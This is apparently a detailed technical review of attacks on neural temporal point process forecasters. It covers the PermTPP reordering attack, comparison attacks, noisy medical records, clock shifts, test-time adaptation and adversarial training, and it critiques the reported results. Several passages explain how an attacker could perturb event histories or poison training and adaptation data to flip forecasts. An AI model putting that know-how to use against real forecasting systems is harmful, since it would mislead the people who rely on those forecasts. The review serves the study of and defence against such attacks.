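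where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices and $D$ is the length of the vectors. The weight $a_{ij}$ determines how much the event in position $j$ affects the noise for position $i$. A final layer reduces the result to one number, $\epsilon_i$.

The noise for a position depends only on that position and earlier ones, but the order depends on the whole sequence, since every event has a score for every position. PermTPP can therefore move a later event into the history the model uses to forecast that event. After the swap in the four-event example, the model has to forecast the true third event, an a at time 4, but its history already contains that event, moved to time 2.9. An attacker can do this only by rewriting a stored record, because in a live forecast the event has not happened yet.

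Training adjusts both networks to minimise a sum of three terms over all sequences:

$$\mathcal{L} + \rho_D\,\text{Dist} + \rho_{AB}\sum_{i<n}\Big[\,t_{\pi_i} + \epsilon_i - t_{\pi_{i+1}} - \epsilon_{i+1}\Big]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. (The full version also penalises a negative first timestamp.) The times in the last term come from the soft permutation.

The attacker tries to lower $\mathcal{L}$, the log-likelihood of the true events given the altered history. In $\mathcal{L}$, the event-free interval before each true event starts at the altered time of the previous event. Under a constant rate $\lambda$, moving the previous event earlier by $\delta$ therefore lowers the log-likelihood by $\lambda\delta$. The predicted time also moves earlier by $\delta$, because the expected wait starts at the last recorded event. An attack can thus change the time error even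 for a model whose predicted waits ignore the history.

The last term penalizes events that are out of their chosen order. In the example, it starts at $4 - 2 = 2$, before any noise, and reaches zero once the two times are in order. The order can still break if that lowers the other two terms by more than it raises this one.

Chakraborty and colleagues write that they explicitly control how much the attack shuffles events, but $\text{Dist}$, the version of the distance that the attack optimises, does little to limit shuffling. Its time part compares the new timestamps with the old ones position by position. For any reordering $\pi$, the noise $\epsilon_i = t_i - t_{\pi_i}$ restores the original timestamps, so both the time part and the ordering penalty are zero. For example, the marks c, a, b, a at the true times 1, 2, 4 and 7 have a time distance of zero from the true sequence. The other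 part of $\text{Dist}$ depends on the model's probabilities for the true marks, not on how many marks have moved. The loss therefore favours attacks that keep the timestamps and shuffle the marks among them.

Once trained, the two networks alter a new sequence in a single pass, whereas projected gradient descent takes many steps for each sequence. This should make PermTPP fast, as Chakraborty and colleagues claim in their abstract, but they give no running times.

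### Two of the four datasets are sampled signals

Chakraborty and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Imbalance in the table is the ratio of the most common mark's frequency to the rarest mark's, averaged over sequences.

| Dataset | Sequences | Average length | Marks | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 2,000 | 51 | 17 | 25.7 |
| Twitter | 22,000 | 41 | 3 | 22.0 |
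| Electricity | 10,000 | 300 | 5 | 65.1 |
| Health | 10,000 | 500 | 5 | 41.5 |

The dataset names can mislead. *Retrieving Continuous Time Event Sequences using Neural Temporal Point Processes* (Gupta et al., 2023) describes data from the same sources. Its Health data are electrocardiogram recordings from heart patients, cut into pieces, rather than diagnoses or treatments. In the Electricity data, each event is a reading from a household device, and its mark is the change in power use. The Health marks are derived similarly. The Twitter events are retweets, marked by whether the user is ordinary, mildly famous or an influencer.

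Taobao and Twitter record things people did at irregular times, whereas Electricity and Health are measured signals turned into events. If a device takes readings at nearly regular intervals, the time of the next reading is easy to predict, which would explain why the time error on Electricity is only 0.005 without an attack. Because Health comes from measured signals, results on it are weak evidence about the kind of attacks on patient records discussed earlier.

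The reported event totals do not match the number and length of the sequences. For Health, 10,000 sequences of 500 events make 5 million events, but Chakraborty and colleagues list 60 million. Gupta and colleagues give the same total for their much larger collection, so the experiments probably used a sample of that collection.

### The attacks used for comparison

PermTPP was compared with four other attacks. Two of them, projected gradient descent and the momentum method, come from image recognition, and Khorshidi and colleagues had already tried both on unmarked point processes. The other two, RTS-D and RTS-P, are evidently Liu and colleagues' deterministic and probabilistic attacks on ordinary time series.

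Liu and colleagues wanted to spoil the forecast of one series by altering only others, as when someone trades in several stocks to mislead a forecast for another. With $x$ as the past values, $\delta$ as the changes and $z$ as the future values, the attacker picks a false target $t_{\text{adv}}$ and minimises

$$\big\|\, \mathbb{E}[\chi(z) \mid x + \delta] - t_{\text{adv}} \,\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\chi$ selects the forecasts to attack. No value may change by more than $\eta$, at most $\kappa$ series may change at all, and the target series must stay as they are.

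The deterministic attack first runs projected gradient descent on all the series, without limiting how many can change. It then adds up the absolute changes in each series, keeps the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals, and restores the rest. These may not be the best $\kappa$ series to attack, because they are chosen based on changes made to all the series together.

The probabilistic attack learns which series to alter. It changes series $i$ with probability

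$$r_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of series and the $\gamma_i$ are learned. It draws the size of the change from a learned normal distribution. The probabilities never add up to more than $\kappa$, so the attack alters at most $\kappa$ series on average, though a single draw may alter more.

Liu and colleagues tested both attacks on a network that forecasts ten series, and measured its error with a loss that compares predicted quantiles with the outcome. On electricity data, the deterministic attack doubled the loss when it altered five series, and the probabilistic attack more than tripled it. On road traffic data, the deterministic attack slightly improved the forecasts when it altered one or three series, but did more damage than the probabilistic attack when it altered five or more.

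These methods change the values of parallel series. An event sequence is a single list whose timestamps the attacker has to change, so the limit on the number of series has no obvious counterpart. Chakraborty and colleagues write that they adapted the methods and had each minimise the log-likelihood, but do not explain how they handled this limit. A poor result for either method may therefore be due to the adaptation.

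### Damage to models trained on clean data

The target in every test was a Transformer Hawkes Process. The table compares PermTPP with the most damaging of the four older attacks in each case. Mark accuracy is in per cent, and time error is in each dataset's own units.

| Dataset and measure | No attack | Best older attack, black-box | PermTPP, black-box | Best older attack, white-box | PermTPP, white-box |
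|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao, mark accuracy | 43.70 | 19.20 (PGD) | 15.97 | 18.43 (PGD) | 9.21 |
| Twitter, mark accuracy | 60.45 | 58.78 (RTS-P) | 56.56 | 58.90 (RTS-P) | 55.84 |
| Electricity, mark accuracy | 92.95 | 92.86 (RTS-P) | 91.87 | 92.78 (RTS-D) | 87.96 |
| Health, mark accuracy | 63.68 | 62.90 (RTS-P) | 61.67 | 62.87 (RTS-P) | 42.64 |
| Taobao, time error | 0.973 | 1.013 (RTS-P) | 1.383 | 1.309 (RTS-P) | 1.350 |
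| Twitter, time error | 0.082 | 0.191 (RTS-P) | 0.115 | 0.187 (RTS-P) | 0.120 |
| Electricity, time error | 0.005 | 0.063 (RTS-P) | 0.053 | 0.072 (RTS-D) | 0.078 |
| Health, time error | 0.036 | 0.056 (RTS-P) | 0.123 | 0.155 (RTS-P) | 0.230 |

PermTPP lowered mark accuracy more than any older attack in all eight comparisons. It raised time error the most in five of eight, but RTS-P raised it more in both Twitter comparisons and in the black-box one on Electricity. PermTPP was the strongest attack in 13 of the 16 comparisons, although Chakraborty and colleagues count 14. Their percentages are relative. For example, their 16.8% advantage in mark accuracy for the black-box attack on Taobao is the difference between 19.20% and 15.97%, or 3.2 percentage points.

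The white-box results are most striking on Taobao and Health. On Taobao, the victim's model predicts fewer than one in ten marks correctly. On Health, its accuracy falls by 21 points, while each older attack lowers it by less than one point. The losses on Twitter and Electricity are about 5 points. Electricity has the most uneven distribution of marks, which may limit the effect of reordering. If one mark makes up 90% of a sequence, at least 81% of randomly chosen pairs share it, and swapping two events with the same mark leaves the order of marks unchanged.

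#### Better time forecasts under attack

Projected gradient descent reduced the time error on Taobao. So did the momentum method and RTS-D, with and without access to the model. The forecast is the mean of the predicted distribution, but the median gives the smallest mean absolute error. For exponential waits with a mean of 1, the average error is 0.736 if the forecast is the mean and 0.693 if it is the median. The difference can be larger when a few waits are very long, as they probably are between visits to a shop. An attack that shortens the predicted waits could therefore reduce the time error while making the predicted distribution worse.

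#### A different random seed

In most of the black-box tests, the attacker's model shared the victim's architecture and training data and differed only in its random seed. This attacker knows more than the one in the bank experiments of Fursov and colleagues, whose substitute model was trained on separate data. Even so, the black-box attack caused only 10% of the white-box loss of mark accuracy on Health and 22% on Electricity, compared with 80% on Taobao and 84% on Twitter. The white-box attack's large reduction in accuracy on Health thus depends almost entirely on knowing the victim's exact weights. An attacker who also had to guess the architecture would probably do worse, though Chakraborty and colleagues don't report results for that case separately.

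In 17 of their 32 comparisons, the older attacks did more damage without access to the victim's model than with it. On Taobao, for instance, RTS-P reduced mark accuracy to 36.77% without access but only to 42.52% with it. These attacks minimise the likelihood, so they need not harm the other two measures to the same degree. But if they had used the victim's gradients well, access should have helped in most comparisons. They may have been poorly tuned, which would explain part of PermTPP's lead over them.

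#### What made the difference

The experiments do not separate the effect of the new order from that of the noise, which could have been done by testing PermTPP with only one of its two stages. Chakraborty and colleagues also did not test a random shuffle of the same size. Shuffling alone might cause much of the attack's effect, particularly if people on Taobao tend to look at several items of the same kind in a row, so that the last mark is a good guess for the next. He and colleagues ran a similar control and found that simply repeating an old post had part of the effect of their full attack.

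The size of the changes is also unknown. Chakraborty and colleagues kept the distances of all the attacks within 10% of each other but do not report the distances themselves, nor the weight $\rho_c$ given to a mismatched mark. If $\rho_c$ were 0.1, a distance of 5 could mean that the timestamps shifted by a total of five units of time, or that 50 marks were mismatched and no timestamps changed. Fifty mismatched marks would alter nearly every position in an average Taobao sequence. Matching the distances also doesn't make the comparison fair, because one attack may change mostly marks and another mostly times. Without measurements at different distances, the results cannot show whether a small change is enough to mislead the model.

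### The claim to be first

Chakraborty and colleagues describe PermTPP as, to their knowledge, the first attack on marked temporal point processes. Khorshidi and colleagues made a similar claim in 2022, but the two claims are compatible because the 2022 models had no marks. The 2025 PermTPP paper does not cite the earlier work, so someone who knew only the later paper could easily think that nobody had attacked event times before.

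Random insertion, from the earlier work, would also have been a useful comparison because it needs no knowledge of the model and, on the fully neural network, shifted the fitted Hawkes parameters of the forecasts more than any gradient attack did. It keeps the number of events constant, so the 2025 distance could be applied to it. The attacker would only have to choose a mark for the false event.

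As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of PermTPP and no later attack on marked point processes. Each published result is a single number without error bars, and some of the older attacks differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. The large losses on Taobao and Health are unlikely to be noise, but the black-box loss of 1.1 points on Electricity could plausibly change with another pair of seeds.

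## Random errors, changed conditions and corrupted training data

A neural point process can make bad forecasts even if nobody deliberately alters its input at test time. A nurse may enter the wrong diagnosis, a pandemic may change when crimes happen, or somebody may have tampered with the training data. The table distinguishes these problems from test-time attacks.

| Problem | What changes | When | Who or what causes it |
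|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen perturbation | The history that a trained model reads | Before a forecast | An attacker looking for the most harmful change |
| Recording error | Times or marks in the record, more or less at random | Whenever somebody or something records an event | Staff, clocks and sensors, without intent |
| Changed conditions | The events themselves, while the record stays accurate | Usually after training | The world |
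| Poisoning | The training data | Before or during training | An attacker |

Random errors and attacks can't always be distinguished by looking at a false timestamp alone. A clerk can accidentally make the same edit as an attacker, who chooses it for its effect.

### Wrong times and diagnoses in medical records

In *Robust Deep Hawkes Process under Label Noise of Both Event and Occurrence*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how training on faulty records affects attention-based point processes. They used two public hospital datasets, MIMIC-II (75 marks) and MIMIC-III (19 marks). In the training data, they corrupted each event's time, mark or both with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. They left the test data clean, so the experiment measures the effect of learning from bad records, not how a trained model reacts to a bad history.

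Each wrong time was shifted by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8. In MIMIC-II, times run from 0 to 5.38 and cover seven years, so the standard deviation is about one year. Errors that large also change the order of events, and they are a poor model of small recording errors, such as a nurse entering a measurement an hour late.

Tan and colleagues trained the self-attentive Hawkes process on clean MIMIC-II data and on versions with wrong times, wrong marks, or both. They compared the intensities inside each network trained on corrupted data with those inside the network trained on clean data. The two kinds of error together changed the intensities by more than the sum of their separate effects.

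The prediction errors for the same model, given in the next table, do not show this pattern. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over marks, with rare and common marks counting equally. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares each time error before averaging, so large errors count for more than in the mean absolute error.

| Errors in the training data | Macro F1 (%) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 3.9 |
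| Times only, 10% | 26.8 | 10.6 |
| Marks only, 10% | 22.4 | 8.6 |
| Both, 10% | 21.9 | 9.5 |
| Times only, 20% | 27.8 | 11.4 |
| Marks only, 20% | 18.0 | 9.8 |
| Both, 20% | 19.1 | 10.8 |

At 10%, wrong times lower F1 by 10.1 points and wrong marks lower it by 14.5, but both together lower it by only 15.0. The time error is also lower with both kinds of error than with wrong times alone. Tan and colleagues ran the same test on their own model. Across the two models, the combined damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages in only one of eight comparisons, by 0.8 points of F1, which is less than the spread between repeated runs. The claim of a compounded effect therefore rests on the internal intensities of one model on one dataset.

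#### Three remedies

The Robust Deep Hawkes Process adds three remedies to a network much like the self-attentive one. For marks, it replaces the usual loss, $-\log p$, with

$$\frac{1 - p^{\beta}}{\beta},$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the recorded mark. As $\beta$ approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss, and at $\beta = 1$ it is simply $1 - p$. Tan and colleagues use 0.7. Suppose the model gives a recorded mark a probability of 0.01, perhaps because the record is wrong. The slope of the usual loss there is 100, fifty times its slope at $p = 0.5$. With the new loss, the slopes are 4.0 and 1.2, so a mark that looks wrong has only about three times the pull of an uncertain one. The drawback is that a correct record of a rare diagnosis also looks wrong, and it loses influence too.

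For times, each training event gets its own adjustable offset. With $t_i$ as the recorded time and $\hat t_i$ as the predicted one, training minimises

$$\big|\,\hat t_i + o_i - t_i\,\big|, \qquad o_i = m_i^2\, t_i - n_i^2\,(1 - t_i),$$

where $m_i$ and $n_i$ lie between $-1$ and 1 and start almost at zero. Because the formula squares them, the offsets grow very slowly at first. The network has time to learn the patterns that many events share, and the offsets later absorb what is peculiar to single events. Forecasts do not use the offsets.

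The offset formula works for times between 0 and 1, where $o_i$ can have either sign. For a recorded time above 1, neither part of the formula can be negative, so the offset can account for a record that is too late but not one that is too early. Since the times in MIMIC-II go up to 5.38, the remedy would miss about half of the errors in most of that range, unless the code rescales the times first.

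The third remedy is a small network that takes an example's time loss and mark loss and returns a weight for each. Tan and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data before adding errors, about 26 patients on MIMIC-II, and train this network on those clean sequences. In the printed formula, the network minimises the weighted loss on the clean data, which it could do by making every weight small. The formula is probably incomplete, because they base the network on an earlier method that judges weights by how well the main network then performs on clean data.

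#### How much the remedies help

The next table gives results when wrong marks are equally likely to be any other type, and times are wrong as well.

| Dataset and measure | Model | No errors | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II, macro F1 (%) | Transformer Hawkes Process | 40.3 | 25.7 | 14.6 |
| | Self-attentive | 36.9 | 21.9 | 15.6 |
| | Robust | 40.4 | 31.0 | 20.6 |
| MIMIC-III, macro F1 (%) | Transformer Hawkes Process | 19.7 | 14.3 | 7.9 |
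| | Self-attentive | 30.6 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| | Robust | 34.6 | 26.2 | 23.5 |
| MIMIC-II, RMSE | Transformer Hawkes Process | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| | Robust | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| MIMIC-III, RMSE | Transformer Hawkes Process | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| | Robust | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The results for marks are good evidence of robustness. On MIMIC-II, the robust model and the Transformer Hawkes Process start with about the same F1, and the robust model is six points ahead at 30% noise. On MIMIC-III, the robust model keeps two thirds of its F1 score, while the self-attentive model loses three quarters. The Transformer Hawkes Process does better in one noise setting on MIMIC-II, where each mark has a 10% chance of turning into one fixed other type. It scores 29.0% there against the robust model's 26.3%, although Tan and colleagues report that the robust model has the best F1 on MIMIC-II in every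 noise setting.

The evidence for robustness is weaker for time prediction. The robust model has the lowest time error throughout, but this is true even without errors in the data, so it does not clearly show that the model is more robust. At the highest noise level, its RMSE rises by 40% on MIMIC-II and 28% on MIMIC-III, compared with 32% and 9% for the Transformer Hawkes Process.

The table omits the self-attentive model's time errors because that model failed even on clean data. Its RMSE on MIMIC-III was about 1,550. On MIMIC-II, its RMSE under noise was around 10, although no prediction within the seven-year window can be wrong by more than 5.38.

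Tan and colleagues also removed the offsets and the learned weights one at a time. At 30% noise on MIMIC-II, the RMSE rose from 0.84 to 1.07 without the offsets and to 0.97 without the learned weights. The F1 score changed by less than 1.5 points in either case, so the new loss for marks may account for most of the improvement in F1, but they did not report a test without that loss.

A last experiment used real labelling mistakes. Experts had labelled breathing events during sleep as one of four types, and then relabelled the validation and test data more carefully. The robust model reached an F1 score of 69%, compared with 41% for the self-attentive model and 18% for the Transformer Hawkes Process. But the test set has only 26 sequences, with one event to predict in each. No version was trained on corrected labels, so it is also impossible to tell how much of the robust model's lead comes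 from handling mistakes and how much from suiting the data better.

### Clocks out of step

Recording errors are not always independent. If a hospital monitor's clock is two minutes off, all its timestamps are off by the same amount. *Learning Hawkes Processes Under Synchronization Noise* (Trouleau, Etesami and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in classical Hawkes processes with several streams of events, each shifted in time by its own unknown amount. The goal is to learn which streams influence which.

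Suppose events in stream A trigger events in stream B, and each A event adds $0.8\exp(-\text{elapsed time})$ to B's intensity. An A event at time 1.0 then contributes 0.72 to the intensity at a B event at 1.1. If A's timestamps are 0.2 too late, the A event is recorded at 1.2, after the B event, and contributes zero. With many such reversals, maximum likelihood estimates show influence in both directions, but with still larger shifts they show hardly any.

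In simulations with ten streams and a decay rate of 1, shifts with a variance of 1 caused the standard method to misjudge more than 25% of the possible links. Reporting no links at all would have given a lower error rate, about 20%, because only about a fifth of the possible links existed.

Trouleau and colleagues propose estimating the shifts together with the other parameters. This is difficult for the same reason that gradients miss the effect of a swap in PermTPP. As a trial shift moves the A event towards the B event, A's contribution rises smoothly to 0.8, then drops to zero when the order reverses. Trouleau and colleagues smooth out the drop by letting each event have a very brief influence backwards in time. Their method identified nearly all links correctly with a variance of 1. With much larger shifts, both methods failed, and over part of that range they did worse than random guessing.

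The gain on real data was small. On recordings from ten neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, the method estimated an average shift of 12.5 milliseconds, and the log-likelihood on unseen data rose from 0.428 to 0.431. The true shifts in these recordings are unknown, so nobody can check the estimate.

*Cumulants of Hawkes Processes are Robust to Observation Noise* (Trouleau, Etesami and colleagues, 2021) proves that certain summary statistics do not change when each event's recorded time shifts by an independent random amount. One of these statistics is the covariance between two streams, added up over all time lags. Random shifts move some of the covariance from one lag to another but leave the total the same. In the paper's experiments, estimates based on such totals stayed stable, while likelihood-based estimates did not. The totals show which streams influence each other but give little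 information about how quickly, which is also needed to forecast the next event.

Both papers study classical models. Neural point processes also learn by maximum likelihood and process events in recorded order, so unsynchronized clocks could cause similar errors in them, but neither paper tests this.

### When the world changes

Forecasts can fail after conditions change, even if every timestamp is correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines domain shift as a difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Label shift is a narrower case in which the frequency of each outcome changes but the distribution of inputs that go with each outcome stays the same. In event sequences, outcome frequencies rarely change without the inputs changing too, because each outcome becomes part of later inputs. If burglaries become more common,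 for example, they also become more common in the histories used to make forecasts.

Khorshidi and colleagues tested how the Covid-19 pandemic affected their two recurrent networks. They trained both on crimes reported to the Chicago police from 2016 to 2018, then tested them separately on 2019 and 2020. The 2019 test serves as a control, since models normally lose some accuracy over time. The fully neural network modelled the crimes better, but the exponential-hazard model was more robust to the pandemic, judged by the percentage change in its negative log-likelihood.

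That percentage is unreliable because it depends on the unit of time. Suppose that, with time in hours, one model's negative log-likelihood per event rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and another's from 1.00 to 1.15. The increases are 20% and 15%, so the second model looks more robust. Measuring time in minutes adds $\log 60$, or about 4.09, to all four values. The increases become 2.2% and 2.9%, so the first model looks more robust. In nats, the increases are 0.10 and 0.15 in either unit. The same increase in nats is also a larger percentage for a model that starts with a lower positive score, and the fully neural network was the better of the two models.

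#### Adapting during use

One response to such changes is to correct a model while it is in use. *Test-Time Adaptation for Event Prediction via Lightweight Adapters* (Grover, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents ETTA, which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and adds two small modules. One adjusts the times between events and the other adjusts the scores for each mark. On five real datasets, ETTA lowered the RMSE of neural point processes by up to 20.3% and raised their accuracy by up to 4.9%. For large language models that predict events, it lowered RMSE by up to 23.1% and raised accuracy by up to 9.0%.

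Adaptation may give an attacker a new opportunity. *COSA* (Im and Kwon, 2026) uses recent outcomes to correct a fixed model's forecasts of ordinary time series, which is possible because the true outcome becomes known soon after each prediction. An event model that adapted in this way would also learn from any fake events in the record, so an attacker could poison the correction without changing the original training data. For example, the correction might rescale predicted waits to match recent ones. If true waits average ten minutes and an attacker inserts a fake event in the middle of each, the recorded waits average five minutes, and the correction learns to halve the model's forecasts. The forecasts stay too short after the attacker stops, until enough genuine waits have been recorded.

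### Poisoning the training data

Khorshidi and colleagues, like Chakraborty and colleagues, attacked trained networks by altering their inputs, so these attacks don't measure the effect of poisoning the training data. The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who put random errors into training data.

The results for random errors give a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do. Random errors in 10% of training events cut the F1 score of the Transformer Hawkes Process on MIMIC-II from 40% to 26%. An attacker able to alter 10% of the events could do the same damage by reproducing those errors, and might do more by choosing which errors to introduce. However, 10% is a large share of events to falsify, and a typical time error of about a year is also large.

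Testing a model with random errors reveals little about how it would perform against an attacker with a narrow aim. Suppose that diagnosis a leads to b in 55% of cases and to c in 45%, so a model that learns these frequencies predicts b. Relabelling 10% of events at random, with the new labels spread evenly over 75 marks, reduces the shares to about 50% and 41%, and the model still predicts b. If an attacker instead relabels b as c in 6% of the cases that follow a, the shares become 49% and 51%, and the model predicts c. If events that follow a make up 1% of the record, the attacker has changed 0.06% of it. The model's overall accuracy would hardly change, so an average over all marks could easily hide the damage.

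One of the noise settings comes a little closer to this, because it always turns a given mark into the same wrong one, though nobody chose the pairs to do harm. In five of six comparisons, this setting lowered the robust model's F1 score more than evenly spread errors did.

The three remedies would probably protect less against poisoning than against accidental errors. The loss for marks discounts records that look improbable, but in the example c already has a probability of 45%, so a false c looks normal. The offsets are meant for errors that affect single events, so if an attacker delays every event of one type by the same amount, the network can learn the delay as a genuine pattern. The learned weights depend on a small clean set, and an attacker who could alter the records of those 26 or so patients could make the weighting harm the model.

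### From random noise to an attacker

It is tempting to conclude that a model that withstands random noise will also withstand an attacker. That conclusion needs several further assumptions.

Robustness to noise can be evidence of robustness to an attack only if the noise and the attack enter at the same point. Tan and colleagues corrupted the training data and tested on clean histories, so a model could score perfectly in their experiment and still fail whenever somebody edits the current history.

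They also have to involve the same kinds of change. The noise in these studies moves and relabels events but doesn't add any. A trader or bank client mostly adds events, and a model that is insensitive to moved events could still be very sensitive to added ones.

The assumption about size is the most likely to hold. Random errors of about a year are larger than the changes most attackers could hide, so a model that copes with them has passed a hard test for error size.

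The weakest assumption is that average damage indicates the worst damage. Suppose a forecast depends on $n$ past gaps, and the loss has the same slope $g$ in each. If each gap changes by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The loss typically changes by about $\epsilon g\sqrt{n}$, and it falls about half of the time. An attacker who chooses every direction raises the loss by $\epsilon g n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as much. This factor is 7 for an average Taobao sequence and 22 for the Health data. The difference in effect between random and chosen orders in Goldblum and colleagues' trading experiment on Ford stock fits this pattern.

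The gap between an attack and random noise is smaller when a forecast depends on only a few events. In the Hawkes example, an attacker's shifts have only about 1.5 times the effect of random shifts of the same size. Many neural models do about as well with only recent events, so tests with random noise may be more informative for them than the square root implies. But such tests become less informative as a network uses a longer history.

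An actual attack can still be weaker than random noise if its method is poor or designed for a different goal. On the fully neural network, for instance, Khorshidi and colleagues' random insertion shifted the fitted parameters more than their guided insertion did. Random noise takes little compute and can expose a weakness that a particular attack misses, so it is a useful test to run alongside attacks.

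Small timing errors have little effect on some statistics, whether the errors are random or chosen by an attacker. If no event moves by more than a minute, the number of events in a given month can change only through events within a minute of its start or end. The long-run totals in Trouleau and colleagues' 2021 paper should therefore also be robust to an attacker who can only make small shifts, but they would not be robust to one who can add events.

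Inferring robustness to noise from robustness to attacks is safer than the reverse. If no change within a given limit can do much harm, no random change within that limit can either. But random errors can exceed the limit. When their standard deviation is 0.8, about 90% of shifts are larger than the 0.1 that Khorshidi and colleagues allowed in their gradient attacks, so a model proven safe up to 0.1 could still fail on badly kept records.

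## Training models to withstand attacks

Ordinary training uses only unaltered histories, so it does not penalise a model for reacting badly to altered ones. Adversarial training makes the most harmful change it can to each training history and trains the model to forecast the true events anyway. The remedies of Tan and colleagues assume that the training records themselves are wrong, whereas adversarial training assumes that they are right and aims for good forecasts from histories that someone falsifies later.

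### A game between attacker and model

Chakraborty and colleagues write adversarial training as a game with two players. The model has weights $w$. The attacker has the two PermTPP networks, one for the order of events and one for their times, with weights $\theta$ and $\phi$. For each true sequence $H$, these networks produce an altered sequence $H'$. The two players pull the same sum in opposite directions:

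$$\max_{w}\;\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\sum_{H}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}(H \mid w, H') + \rho_D\,\text{Dist}(H,H') + \rho_{AB}\,R(H')\,\Big] .$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood of the true events given the altered history, $\text{Dist}$ is the penalty on large changes, and $R$ is the penalty on events out of their chosen order. The paper gives only this formula, but such problems are usually solved by alternating between the players. One round would go as follows.

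1. The model reads a batch of true sequences and computes its summary of the history at each event.
2. The attacker's networks turn these summaries into altered sequences. The marks a, b, a, c at times 1, 2, 4 and 7 might become a, a, b, c at 1, 2.9, 3.1 and 7.
3. The model forecasts each true event from the altered history. Suppose the probability of the final c drops from 0.5 to 0.2, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.92.
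4. With $w$ fixed, a gradient step on $\theta$ and $\phi$ lowers the sum. The attacker gets better at finding harmful changes that are still small.
5. With $\theta$ and $\phi$ fixed, the attacker alters the batch again, and a gradient step on $w$ raises the probability of c given the altered history.

If step 4 happens too rarely, the attacker doesn't keep up with the model, and the model trains against weak attacks. Even a fully trained attacker can produce only the changes that its two networks can express, and it uses the same networks for every sequence. Training with projected gradient descent (PGD) instead runs a new search each time a sequence comes up.

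That search slows training considerably. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the model. Ten steps of PGD add ten more of each, so training takes about eleven times as long. A round with PermTPP needs two backward passes through the model, one for each player, so it should be faster than PGD on short sequences. On long sequences, the permutation network adds a lot of computation, because it scores 1.75 billion pairs of events each time the attacker goes through the 7,000 Health training sequences. Chakraborty and colleagues report no training times.

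The mark penalty in $\text{Dist}$, which partly works against the attacker, also affects the model's training. Because the model is trained to maximise the whole sum, the penalty favours making the true mark less probable. With $\rho_D\rho_c = 2$, for example, training would push the true mark's probability back down whenever it rose above 0.5, unless the model's step leaves the penalty out.

### Training with older attacks

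Chakraborty and colleagues trained a Transformer Hawkes Process against three older attacks: PGD, the momentum method, and RTS-D, the deterministic attack from time-series forecasting. They then attacked the resulting models with PermTPP and the older attacks. The table shows the results for PermTPP, with mark accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and measure | Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training | Momentum training | RTS-D training |
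|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao, mark accuracy | None | 43.70 | 46.31 | 46.53 | 47.09 |
| | Black-box | 15.97 | 41.52 | 41.42 | 41.58 |
| | White-box | 9.21 | 18.56 | 19.94 | 21.12 |
| Taobao, time error | None | 0.973 | 0.908 | 0.905 | 0.860 |
| | Black-box | 1.383 | 1.163 | 1.138 | 1.061 |
| | White-box | 1.350 | 1.265 | 1.295 | 1.228 |
| Health, mark accuracy | None | 63.68 | 64.37 | 64.36 | 64.34 |
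| | Black-box | 61.67 | 49.83 | 61.65 | 60.29 |
| | White-box | 42.64 | 40.80 | 53.67 | 49.14 |
| Health, time error | None | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| | Black-box | 0.123 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| | White-box | 0.230 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.041 |

On Taobao, adversarial training about doubles mark accuracy under the white-box attack, but the attack still lowers accuracy by 26 to 28 points in the three defended models, compared with 34 points in the ordinary model. A defended model does much better against the kind of attack it trained on. After PGD training, white-box PGD lowers mark accuracy by only 4 points, to 42.00%, whereas it lowers the ordinary model's accuracy to 18.43%.

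With adversarial training, black-box attacks caused losses of about 5 points instead of 28, but these figures may overstate the protection. Chakraborty and colleagues do not say whether the attacker's model had the same adversarial training as the victim's. If it had only ordinary training, the two models differed in much more than their random seed, and the attack may have transferred badly. This explanation fits the results on Taobao, where the black-box attack caused 80% of the white-box loss of mark accuracy without a defence and only 17% to 21% with one. An attacker who knew about the defence could train a substitute model the same way and might regain much of the attack's strength.

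#### Better forecasts without an attack

Adversarial training also improved forecasts from unaltered histories, although in image recognition it often reduces accuracy on unaltered images. A small example shows how it can make forecasts from unaltered data worse. Suppose the last and next gaps between events are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages, and the best forecast of the next gap is 0.5 times the last one. The mean squared error is then 0.75. An attacker who knows the outcome and can shift the last gap by 0.3 in either direction raises the error to 0.98. Training against this attacker reduces the weight on the last gap from 0.5 to about 0.28, which lowers the error under attack to 0.93 but raises the error without an attack to 0.80.

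The model becomes more robust by giving less weight to its input. This lowers accuracy if the original weight was right, but raises it if ordinary training had overfitted and made the weight too large. Overfitting is plausible on Taobao, where the model had only about 1,400 training sequences. On Health, which had 7,000 much longer sequences, mark accuracy without an attack rose by only 0.7 points. Training on randomly shifted timestamps might give the same benefit with almost no extra computation, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not include that comparison.

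Adversarial training can also seem to work because of an effect known in image recognition as label leaking. The training attacks use the true next event to choose their changes, so the changes carry information about that event, which a model can learn to exploit. The model would then do well in tests where the attacker knows the outcome, but would be no safer from an attacker who doesn't. White-box RTS-P raised mark accuracy by 0.9 to 1.0 points on all three defended Taobao models, which could be due to label leaking or to chance.

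#### Why PGD training failed on Health

On Health, mark accuracy was lower after PGD training than after ordinary training, by 2 points under the white-box attack and 12 points under the black-box one. One likely reason is that PGD hardly affects marks on this dataset. With full access to the ordinary model, it lowered mark accuracy by 0.05 points but raised the time error from 0.036 to 0.047. Training on PGD's altered sequences therefore prepared the model for false timestamps but hardly at all for false orders. Consistent with this, all three defences removed most of the damage that PermTPP did to time forecasts.

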